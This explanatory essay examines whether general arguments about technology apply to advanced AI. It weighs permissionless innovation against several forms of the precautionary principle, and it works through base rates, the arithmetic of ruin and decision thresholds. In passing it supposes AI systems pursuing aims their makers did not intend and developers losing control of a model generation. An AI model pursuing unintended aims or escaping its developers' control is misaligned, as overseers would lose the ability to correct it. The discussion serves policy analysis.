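# Do General Arguments About Technology Apply to Advanced AI?

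## What it takes for an argument about technology to apply to AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow arguments about technology in general. Some say that innovation should stay unrestricted until someone shows that it causes harm. Others say that unknown dangers call for caution, that past alarms about machines proved mistaken, or that nobody can stop a technology once it becomes possible. People developed most of this reasoning in response to earlier inventions such as railways, pesticides and the internet. They disagree about how much of it applies to advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled people across a wide range of mental work.

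In September 2026, two columnists took opposite sides within a fortnight. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, argued that every new technology has brought an overblown panic, and recalled newspapers of the 1940s that called the first electronic computers a "controlled monster" and warned that the monster might soon be in control. Sharma (2026), in *No fear of the future*, called AI "unlike any technology that we have ever seen before" and found it strange that people were so calm. He wrote that the steam engine, electricity and information technology all eventually raised the rewards of moderately skilled office workers, whereas AI threatens to push those workers out of the labour force.

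Both columnists could be right. People may have feared bicycles and television for no good reason, and AI may still be different. Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, a newsletter piece that covers nine panics from Socrates' worry about writing to the internet, grants that this time could be different but bets that it won't be. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that AI can be the latest in a long line of technological miracles and also that developers must improve it more slowly.

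Whether an argument about past technologies applies to AI depends on whether AI differs from them in a way that affects why they turned out well or badly. A list of false alarms does not settle much, and neither does a claim that AI is new, because every technology is new in some respect.

### The unstated premise

Arguments that move from technology to AI mostly share a form:

1. Earlier technologies had a certain property.
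2. Because they had it, a certain policy suited them.
3. AI is a technology.
4. So the policy suits AI.

Someone might argue that light regulation suits AI because it suited an earlier technology, the online services of the 1990s. Light regulation suited those services because courts and companies could mostly put right, afterwards, the harm they did. A reader can accept this, and accept that AI is a technology, and still consistently reject the conclusion. The argument also needs the premise, which people rarely state, that the harm AI does can mostly be put right afterwards too. Calling AI a technology doesn't establish that premise, because ploughs, vaccines and nerve gas are also technologies, and they have little in common beyond the fact that people made them for a purpose.

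A general argument about technology applies to AI if the premise that explains the past outcomes also holds for AI. If that premise is false for AI, the argument fails, no matter how many past cases fit it. Identifying the premise is usually harder than checking whether it holds for AI, because people tend to cite how a past case ended (the feared harm didn't happen) and leave out why.

Bank tellers are a good test case. Cash machines were supposed to end the job, Dossier recalls, yet the number of tellers rose for decades as branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. That outcome depended on the machine taking over one task, handing out cash, and leaving others that it could not do. The best answer to whether the same holds for AI comes from Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by two groups who disagree sharply about the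 long run. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts gradual change like that brought by electricity.

The two groups agree that as long as AI takes over tasks one at a time, the people who did a task can probably switch to another, but that this would stop being true with strong AGI. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do in cognitive work, including learning new tasks and working on its own. If a teller moved to a new task, such a system would learn that task too, and do it faster and more cheaply. Calling a system "AI" therefore doesn't settle whether the teller argument applies to it. The argument applies to AI that falls short of strong AGI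 but not to strong AGI, at least for mental work.

A defender of the general argument can fairly reply that it was meant only to show what is likely. Most technologies turned out well, so AI probably will too, and anyone who thinks otherwise owes some evidence. The argument then depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one, and a base rate, how often something happened within that set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 past technologies let people repair their mistakes easily. Someone who knows only that the next invention is a technology should estimate about a 95 percent chance that it will too. But suppose the five exceptions were all organisms that spread by themselves once released, and the next invention is also such an organism. Then the other 95 cases are irrelevant. A base rate is a starting estimate for people who lack better information,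 and direct information about the relevant property outweighs it.

AI also belongs to many reference classes. It is software, a commercial product and a technology with military uses, and some people would rather compare it with the arrival of a new intelligent species. Each class suggests a different base rate. Narrowing the class makes the cases more like AI but leaves hardly any of them, and there is no agreed rule for balancing similarity against the number of cases. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts great weight on the historical record, looking for a common pattern behind a century of failed forecasts of technological doom, but even it concedes that each forecast has its own reasoning, which should be judged apart from the pattern.

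Arguments for caution must meet the same test. Builders used asbestos for decades while the cancers it causes were still developing in the people who had breathed it, and earlier limits would have saved many lives. An argument from asbestos to AI needs the premise that AI's worst harm would also develop unnoticed while its use spread. That may be true, but the asbestos case alone gives no reason to think so.

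### Learning from accidents, in aviation and in nuclear war

We can show how the test is useful without discussing AI. One example is the advice to learn from accidents by putting a technology to use, studying what goes wrong, and fixing it.

Commercial flight became safe largely through learning from accidents. In early 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in passenger service, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months. Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers at Farnborough put a Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it to imitate flights, until the metal tore. They concluded that repeated pressurisation had fatigued the cabin, and manufacturers used that finding to design later jets. Investigators have worked in much the same way ever since. They recover the wreckage and flight recorders and establish a cause, and regulators then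 make every operator of that type of aircraft correct it.

The argument from aviation safety depends on several conditions that made it possible to learn from crashes. A crash is terrible for those on board, but it leaves the investigators, the regulators and the rest of the fleet intact. It also leaves evidence. Other aircraft of the same or a similar design keep flying, so the lesson is useful, and authorities can ground those aircraft until they have learned it.

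The advice that made flying safe is useless against nuclear war, even though aircraft and nuclear missiles are both technologies and draw on some of the same engineering. A full exchange between major powers could kill a large share of humanity and destroy the governments, laboratories and universities that would otherwise investigate what went wrong. Nobody can count on a long series of such wars in which the damage falls a little each time, so people have to prevent the first one.

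Although a nuclear war does not meet the conditions that aviation meets, accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons do, and people have learned from them. In 1961 an American bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Neither exploded, and engineers could study how close the safety switches had come to failing. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line so that their leaders could reach each other quickly. So whether the premise holds depends more on the type of failure than on the technology, and we should expect the same with AI. A chatbot that gives one customer a wrong refund resembles an ordinary accident, and the aviation argument may apply to it. A failure that reached everyone before anybody could respond would be closer to a nuclear war.

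### What the main positions assume

Four positions dominate the debate, and each leans on a premise that the test can pick out.

Supporters of permissionless innovation argue that people should be free to develop and sell a new technology by default, and that governments should regulate it only once someone has shown that it causes serious harm or argued convincingly that it will. This rule suits technologies whose harms become visible while still small enough to repair.

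Supporters of precaution appeal to the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. Stronger forms require the innovator to show that the product is safe. The argument depends on the premise that waiting for certainty is riskier than acting early. That premise can be false, because delaying a technology can also harm people. Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later.

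On a third view, AI is another general-purpose technology, meaning one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as electricity did. People who hold this view emphasise diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life after its invention. According to Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor expect barriers to adoption to hold AI back more than any lack of ability in the systems. They assume that new abilities in a laboratory cannot change the world faster than organisations can adopt them.

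The remaining position is that AI is an exception to some or all of this reasoning. Its supporters need to explain which premise fails for AI, and how, because a difference can weaken one argument without affecting another. If Sharma is right that AI displaces the office workers whom earlier inventions favoured, that weakens the familiar advice that education protects people against automation, but it doesn't affect whether companies can learn from accidents.

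### Differences in growth and differences in the thing itself

People who call AI an exception have two quite separate claims in mind, and they often make them in the same breath.

One claim is that AI may speed up its own development, which no earlier technology did in the same way. Better steam engines helped people build better steam engines, but people still did the inventing. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Some writers use the term more strictly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human intervention. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The word "full" is useful because AI can speed up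 research a lot while people still direct it.

That is roughly the situation in late 2026. Amodei describes AI as passing human ability "in domain after domain". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI, though human researchers remained in control. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve its security and its control over how its models behave, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

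The other claim is about what AI is like, however fast it improves. An AI system can act on its own, taking a long series of steps that no person individually chose. Its developers understand poorly how it works, because they train it on data instead of writing rules for its behaviour. Its failures could affect everyone, because copies of one model can run in many places at once and share the same flaw.

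An argument about technology can fail because of AI's growth and still hold up against its other features, or the reverse. "Society has always had time to adapt" depends on pace, so it would be in doubt if AI research sped up tenfold, even if every system were obedient and easy to inspect. "People stay in charge of their tools" does not depend on pace. A system that pursued aims its makers did not intend would be a problem for that argument even if no better system appeared for thirty years. The proposed remedies also address different features. According to Mynavi News, one of the rules Amodei wants in law would make developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, which is meant to limit growth. Compulsory tests and outside audits would be worth having for a powerful, poorly understood system even if progress were slow.

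The joint essay in Asterisk is good evidence that people can accept one of the two claims without the other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect automated research to make AI's abilities grow rapidly, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that other limits, such as a shortage of real-world data, could hold that growth back. Yet all five agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations, and that present AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

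Speed does make the other features harder to deal with. Researchers need time to find out how a new model behaves, and they have less of it if the next model arrives sooner. Amodei therefore asks for a slower pace, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Slower progress would give people longer to understand a system before they had to rely on it, though it would not by itself make a poorly understood system safe.

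## The case for letting innovation proceed

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is the best-known defender of permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview* (March 2025), he described it as a matter of freedom and called the alternative the "mother, may I" approach. He had already applied this view to AI in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He would still keep lawsuits over defective products, consumer protection law and regulators' power to order recalls, because these apply once a product is on the market.

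In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), the philosopher Max More put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction, and asked decision-makers to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harm. The principle grew out of a meeting of the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to extend human life and abilities through technology. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made a similar case about AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. They argued that governments should encourage innovation because the great majority of new technologies benefit society and pose "modest and not irreversible risks".

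Supporters of this position rely on six main arguments.

### Learning from use, and the limits of foresight

People discover many faults in a new technology by using it. A hospital that tries an AI note-taker on one ward might find that it sometimes drops the word "not" from a diagnosis, a fault no committee had thought to look for. Thierer argues that rules made in advance interrupt this learning. They also miss harms nobody imagined, so they can be too weak as well as too strict. He follows J. Storrs Hall in blaming regulation for cutting this learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation.

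The argument depends on people being able to notice and repair mistakes. Thierer more or less admits this when he quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who called mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". The note-taker's mistake is correctable if a doctor reads the notes and only one ward uses the software. It would be much worse if the false diagnoses looked plausible and every hospital in the country had switched to the same software in the same month.

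Officials also know less than the people who build and use a technology. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that buyers and sellers have knowledge that no central planner can gather. Predictions about technology often go wrong. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that radio chips would turn American passports into "terrorist beacons". According to ITIF, the feared tracking never happened, and the chips now speed up passport checks. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* mentions forecasts that underestimated solar power for over a decade while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. A rule based on a wrong prediction can also stay in law for a long time. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultants Deloitte, which found that 68 percent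 of US federal regulations had never changed.

Officials' lack of knowledge favours leaving developers alone only if somebody outside government has that knowledge. People outside government probably do know more about the uses of AI. A radiologist, for example, knows better than a civil servant whether a program helps her read scans. They are less likely to know the dangers of a new model, which even its developers understand poorly. And if nobody can foresee what people will do with a technology, we can't predict that the harm will be modest.

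### The victims of delay

Delay also harms people, and hardly anyone counts them. Econlib (2007) sums up the idea behind More's principle, which is that the progress a society misses by forbidding a change is as much a loss as the harms it can see. Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium similarly warns that standing still carries penalties that may become visible only over time. In Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, Thierer and a co-author wrote that American regulators' delay in approving misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, in the 1980s led to up to 15,000 deaths.

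An invented medicine shows how the calculation works. It would save 10,000 lives a year, and the regulator holds it back for three years to run more trials. The delay costs

10,000 lives a year × 3 years = 30,000 lives.

When patients die waiting for a regulator to approve a medicine, they die of a disease that was already killing people, so nobody blames the regulator. If the regulator had approved the medicine at once and it had poisoned 300 people, there would have been an inquiry. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long.

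The trials could also save lives by revealing that the medicine is dangerous. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that it doesn't work and would kill 50,000 people before doctors noticed. On average, the trials then save 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,000 lives, while the delay causes 0.9 × 30,000 = 27,000 deaths, so the regulator should approve the medicine at once. Waiting would save more lives only if the chance that the medicine is dangerous were above 37.5 percent.

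Thierer and his co-author apply the same reasoning to driverless cars. About 40,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and they cite an estimate that driverless cars could reduce such deaths by up to 90 percent. They also cite a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5 percent regulatory delay causes 15,500 extra deaths and a 25 percent delay causes 112,400. These figures depend on how much safer the cars are than human drivers, and a delay would cause no extra deaths if the cars were only as safe.

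Andreessen goes furthest, writing that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked in reply about the lives that AI could end. Andreessen's claim about "any" slowing is also too broad, because a rule leads to deaths only if it delays the systems that would have prevented them. A limit on the most powerful general models would not stop a hospital from using a program that reads scans, though it might delay a cure that only a stronger model could find. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, makes a related complaint that More wrote as if people had to choose between stopping advanced AI and rushing to build it.

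### When the loss is permanent

Whatever a regulator decides about a medicine, people can go on inventing others. Regulators can still approve a delayed drug later, and doctors can withdraw a bad one. Andreessen thinks the United States was wrong not to build the thousand nuclear power plants that President Nixon called for in 1973, but says Americans can still build them whenever they choose. Nobody can bring back the people who died in the meantime, but society can still change its decision.

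Human extinction would leave nobody to try again, and the same arithmetic then gives a very different answer. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year, and a five-year delay would make it less likely to kill everyone. The delay costs 5 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive, so if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by *p*, it saves *p* × 8 billion lives on average. The gain equals the cost when

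*p* = 5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

If the delay reduces the chance of extinction by more than that, it prevents more deaths than it causes, even without counting people who would have been born later. Counting them would lower the threshold much further. In the medicine example, a 10 percent risk of disaster was worth taking only because people could recover from the disaster.

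More can answer this without denying the danger. He debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone, at an event that Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) appears to date to January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, More stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence, which might save everyone now alive from dying of old age. Counting those deaths makes a delay much harder to justify. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, a five-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by 3.75 percentage points to be worth it. Few people expect AI to abolish death as soon as it arrives, so that figure is close to an upper limit. But someone who shares More's hopes and thinks a delay would lower the risk by only one point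 could reasonably want to go ahead.

A delay might not lower the risk of extinction, and could raise it if careful companies waited and careless ones overtook them. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, Andreessen names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk.

### Incumbents, accidents and defence

Rules can protect the companies that already dominate a market. Andreessen borrows economists' account of Prohibition in the United States, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they could profit from selling illegal drink. He sees the same alliance behind AI regulation. He also points to the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew much larger. ITIF gives a more direct example, a New York taxi association that in 2017 urged the state to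 ban self-driving cars for fifty years.

Regulation burdens small companies more because many compliance costs are fixed. A $1 million safety audit would use up a fifth of the budget of a start-up with $5 million, but only 0.1% of the budget of a company that spends $1 billion. Thierer told a House subcommittee that American AI developers risk being squeezed between European regulation and the rules of individual states. But the argument holds only if regulation is the main thing that keeps rivals out. The cost of computing already keeps most of them out of frontier AI, and lawmakers can exempt small developers. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* uses the case of social media to argue that late regulation can entrench big companies too. The motives of a rule's supporters also don't settle whether the rule is sound. Andreessen concedes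 this, and judging rules by their supporters' motives would also count against his own position, because his firm invests in AI companies.

More adds that wealth protects people. Richer countries have healthier citizens, so a rule that slows growth can cause deaths even if it removes the hazard it targets. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed more than 100,000 people in Haiti. Six weeks later, a far stronger earthquake, of magnitude 8.8, killed about 500 in Chile. Distance from big cities explains part of the difference, but Chile could also afford strong buildings, and its building codes required them. Wealth helps in this way if the disaster leaves a country's institutions working and growth doesn't make the hazard bigger. Growth doesn't make earthquakes stronger, but the AI that makes a country rich may also be able to do it more damage.

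Supporters also expect AI to defend against the dangers it creates. Andreessen wants governments and companies to use it against hackers and biological threats. According to a reply in Persuasion to a proposed ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), the same AI that someone uses to design a deadly virus might help scientists quickly develop a vaccine, or even a universal one. R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment* reports Thierer's view that society should leave creative people room to solve such problems when the harms are real and knowable.

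Whether the defence works depends on timing. In early 2020 scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and production took most of the year, and by then the virus had spread around the world. If AI speeds up only design, it may help the attacker more than the defender. The defence doesn't require permissionless innovation, because a developer could give a new model to vaccine laboratories and security teams some months before selling it to everyone else. The defence also wouldn't help if the defending AI itself failed.

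### The exception inside the doctrine

None of these writers rejects every restriction. Even Andreessen would ban a harmful use of AI if someone discovered one that the law didn't already cover. Thierer allows intervention where critics make a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm. He reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thinks autonomous weapons already meet that test and that precaution is the right default for them. Max More would consider restrictions when a harm's probability and severity are both significant. ITIF accepts precaution for nuclear power because a mistake can be catastrophic.

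So supporters of innovation and supporters of precaution agree that some technologies need control in advance, but they disagree about who must prove what, and how strongly. Suppose an AI system has, on the best available estimate, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 80 million deaths on average. Thierer joins his conditions for strict control with "or", so the system qualifies because the harm would be catastrophic and irreversible. If it had to meet every condition, it would not qualify, since 1 percent is hardly "highly probable". R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his view as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", and that wording might well allow the system. Under More's rule, the decision depends on whether 1 percent counts as significant.

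The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose experts' estimates of a system's danger range from almost zero to 20 percent, and no experiment can narrow that range. On the same evidence, developers may release the system if critics must prove it dangerous, but not if developers must prove it safe.

The writers also disagree about which cases should be exceptions. ITIF calls a ban on autonomous weapons unwise because it would slow research that also has civilian uses, while Thierer treats those weapons as a clear exception. Andreessen calls precaution over nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime.

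### Their replies when AI is the proposed exception

Andreessen denies that AI belongs among the exceptions. In his a16z essay, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argues that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive and therefore has no goals. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still blocks its opponent's plans and sacrifices pieces to win. The danger depends on whether a system reliably acts to bring about some result, and whether people can stop it when they dislike that result.

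Andreessen also asks those who fear extinction for a testable hypothesis and a way to tell when AI is becoming dangerous. That is a fair demand, because anyone who wants to restrict AI should be able to say which behaviour in tests would worry them and which would reassure them. But they can't wait for an extinction to prove them right, and his confidence that people will control AI needs testing too. His other reply is that AI is so easy to copy that stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. That may be a good reason to doubt that a ban would work, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

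In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin relied on expert opinion. They called Elon Musk "completely wrong" to describe AI as a risk to civilisation, and quoted a robotics executive who thought scientists were no more likely to build a murderous AI than to assemble the space station from Lego by accident. Thierer and his co-author also wrote that strong, self-directing AI was still far away. These replies were more convincing when AI was much weaker than it is in late 2026.

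Thierer's main reply doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. He would judge each application separately, and he expects the vast majority to be nothing like a hand grenade or a time bomb. This approach suits a program that does one job, but a general model can do thousands. The model that drafts a shop's emails may also be able to find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, and regulators who approved it for email would have learned nothing about that ability. The Cato Institute's *The AI Future* recommends "iterative governance" as an alternative to predictions of doom or utopia, but this approach assumes there will be time to adjust the rules between one step and the next.

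The reply in Persuasion firmly rejects the extinction argument, calling the scenario a "terrifying fantasy" and denying that AI will form goals of its own or improve itself without limit. But its author concedes that independent experts should monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems, and cites aviation and nuclear energy as precedents. If developers needed that approval before release, the author would be supporting what Thierer calls permissioned innovation, without believing that AI threatens human survival.

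## The case for precaution

The precautionary principle entered law through environmental policy. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, where officials faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. When dozens of factories discharge waste into the same river, most of the fish may die before scientists work out which chemical is killing them. In 1987, ministers at a conference on the North Sea accepted that they might have to restrict the most dangerous substances before scientists had clearly established a link to the damage.

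### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This is the weak form of the principle, because a government may still decide that a measure costs too much, and nobody has to prove that an activity is safe.

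Six years later, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and set out the strong form of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if scientists have not fully established how it causes the harm. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The harm no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the statement doesn't mention cost.

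Some campaigners wanted an even stricter rule. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that governments should stop risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto calls this the super-strong form. He points out that, read literally, it requires complete certainty, which is more than a criminal court needs to convict someone.

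Suppose a company wants to sell an AI tutor to schools, and some psychologists suspect it seriously and permanently damages children's ability to concentrate. Under the weak form, a government could limit its use to an hour a day without waiting for proof, provided the limit's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Under the strong form, the company would have to show the tutor was safe before any school bought it. Blackwelder's version would keep the tutor out of schools until somebody proved it would do no such damage, which no study could do.

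### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak form as a truism, though a useful one when companies demand certainty before they will accept any rule. He objects to the strong form because anyone who applied it consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing, since every option might harm someone.

One of his examples is a stricter limit on arsenic in American drinking water. Meeting it is expensive, and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency warned that some small water companies had closed because of the cost of removing arsenic. Their customers then dug private wells, which contained even more of it. Similarly, some of the materials that replace asbestos can also cause cancer. And a government that keeps out genetically modified crops as a precaution may also keep out "golden rice",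 a variety that could make people in poor countries healthier. In each case, a supporter of the cautious measure could not prove that it was harmless.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain, and they tend to assume that nature is benign and new inventions are dangerous. Someone who thinks this way about AI will worry about a new kind of disaster and forget the diseases that AI might help cure. But people can also underestimate the risks of AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, notes that the profits from selling an AI product are visible today, while a catastrophe is distant and hypothetical.

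A defender of the strong form could answer that only new activities need proof, so a government may always leave things as they are. That answer is definite, but it is a poor one when the present situation is also killing people. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats the strong form as a general rule, but it leaves room for a narrower rule for when one risk deserves more weight than the others.

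### Keeping precaution for catastrophes

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts from maximin, the policy of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd in everyday life because it would forbid crossing a road. Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls: people lack reliable information about probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option secures, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

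Suppose two walkers in a desert have enough water to reach a town by the road. A shortcut would save them an hour, but it may be blocked, and if it is they will die of thirst. They have no idea how likely that is. They should take the road, since saving an hour isn't worth risking their lives. But if a snake has bitten one of them and she will die unless she sees a doctor soon, the hour could save her life. The shortcut is as dangerous as before, but maximin no longer settles what they should do.

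Gardiner's restriction answers Sunstein when there is a cautious option with an acceptable worst outcome. If every option could end in death, as for the bitten walker, it doesn't help us choose between them. Philosophers have also disputed whether Gardiner found the essence of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that precaution is a collection of different practices, like those navigators use, and that these can't be ranked from weak to strong. Even if that is right, Gardiner's conditions are a sensible guide to when to use worst-case reasoning. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases such reasoning more on a wish to avoid risk than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. On that view, better estimates of the probabilities would not by themselves remove the case for caution.

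In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) reserve precaution for harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone, which they call ruin. For everything else, they accept the ordinary method of weighing harms against benefits. Where ruin is possible, they want near-certainty that an activity is safe, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes it.

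They doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of an event that has never happened, so they judge whether ruin is possible by looking at how far damage could spread. They cite the 2008 financial crash. Economic statistics had been so steady since the 1980s that economists spoke of a "great moderation", but banks had meanwhile become so dependent on one another that trouble could spread from one to the next.

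Demanding near-certainty that a technology is safe makes sense only if there is a plausible way for it to cause total and permanent damage, as well as a connected world for the damage to spread through. Otherwise governments should have demanded the same of email, container shipping and phone software. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified crops pose such a danger and want severe limits on them. Someone who finds that danger far-fetched will give more weight to the people who might have eaten golden rice, a genetically modified crop.

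### The arithmetic of ruin

A small chance of ruin can look acceptable each time people take it, and still be unacceptable over a lifetime. Suppose a society runs a 1 percent chance every year of a loss from which it can never recover. Its chance of getting through one year is 0.99, and its chance of getting through 70 years is

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49, or about 49 percent.

So a child born into that society is slightly more likely than not to see the disaster by the age of 70. Taleb and colleagues point out more generally that if people keep taking the same chance of ruin, however small, they will almost certainly be ruined eventually, though it may take a very long time. People could take a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin about 6,900 times before their chance of survival fell to one half.

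The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that surviving one year doesn't affect the risk in the next, and that people never stop taking the risk. If they learned from experience and cut the risk by a tenth each year, they would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. If the danger came from a single step that nobody had to repeat, the total risk would be 1 percent.

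It also assumes that somebody knows the risk. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the technology is harmless and an even chance that it carries the 1 percent yearly risk. The chance of getting through 70 years is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.49 ≈ 0.75.

If the society survives that long, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls only from 50 percent to about 33 percent. Taleb and colleagues are right that a clean record doesn't rule out ruin, though it is some evidence of safety.

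For AI, the relevant repetition may be each new generation of models, since developers could lose control of any of them. If the chance of that is 1 percent per generation and developers release two generations a year, the 49 percent figure applies after 35 years. But if developers get better at controlling AI faster than it becomes more dangerous, the risk will shrink and the calculation will overstate it.

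### Counting both kinds of mistake

Supporters of precaution and supporters of innovation may disagree less than they think. Since 2013 a group of European companies has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of this principle and the precautionary principle are compatible. A regulator can follow both by considering the benefits people would lose if it blocked a safe product, as the weak innovation principle requires, and the harm people would suffer if it allowed a dangerous one, as the weak precautionary principle requires.

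The principles conflict only when people refuse to weigh one of those losses against the other. Blackwelder would not accept a significant risk for any benefit, however large. Kaivanto sees the opposite refusal in the 2019 ITIF report by Castro and McLaughlin, who wrote that speculative worries should not hold back concrete benefits.

His model comes from signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong a signal must be to justify acting on it. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn the toast because they could die if it stayed silent in a fire. Similarly, if wrongly allowing a product would be far worse than wrongly blocking it, the regulator should block it on weak evidence. If wrongly blocking it would be far worse, the regulator should allow it without waiting for more evidence. When neither mistake would be far worse than the other, Kaivanto recommends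 waiting and monitoring.

A simple threshold follows from his model when the available tests can't tell a dangerous product from a safe one. Let *B* be the benefit to society if the product is safe, *H* the harm if it isn't, and *p* the probability that it isn't. Blocking the product brings neither benefit nor harm. Allowing it brings, on average,

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

This is positive when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. Adding *p* × *B* to both sides gives *B* > *p* × (*B* + *H*), so the regulator should allow the product when

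*p* < *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*).

If the harm would be 10 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the harm would be 100 times as large, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1 percent. A product with a 5 percent chance of being harmful should therefore go ahead in the first case but not the second.

Good tests can change that answer. Suppose the product with a 5 percent chance of being harmful, where the harm would be 100 times the benefit, must take a test. The test passes 90 percent of safe products but only 10 percent of harmful ones. If the product passes, the probability that it is harmful falls to about 0.6 percent, and the regulator should allow it. If the test instead passed half of harmful products, a pass would reduce the probability only to about 2.8 percent, and the regulator should still block the product. A developer who wants to release a powerful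 system therefore has good reason to pay for better tests.

Kaivanto also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product briefly and on a small scale while a regulator watches. The small scale limits the harm if the product proves dangerous, and the company and the regulator both learn about its drawbacks before it spreads. Britain's medicines regulator opened a sandbox in 2024 for AI used as a medical device.

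### When the formula gives little guidance

If there is no upper limit on the harm, the threshold falls towards zero, and a regulator following the formula would block anything with the slightest chance of causing it. Taleb and colleagues accept this conclusion. They argue that no gain can justify even a tiny chance of ruin, because a permanent loss is infinite and any gain is finite.

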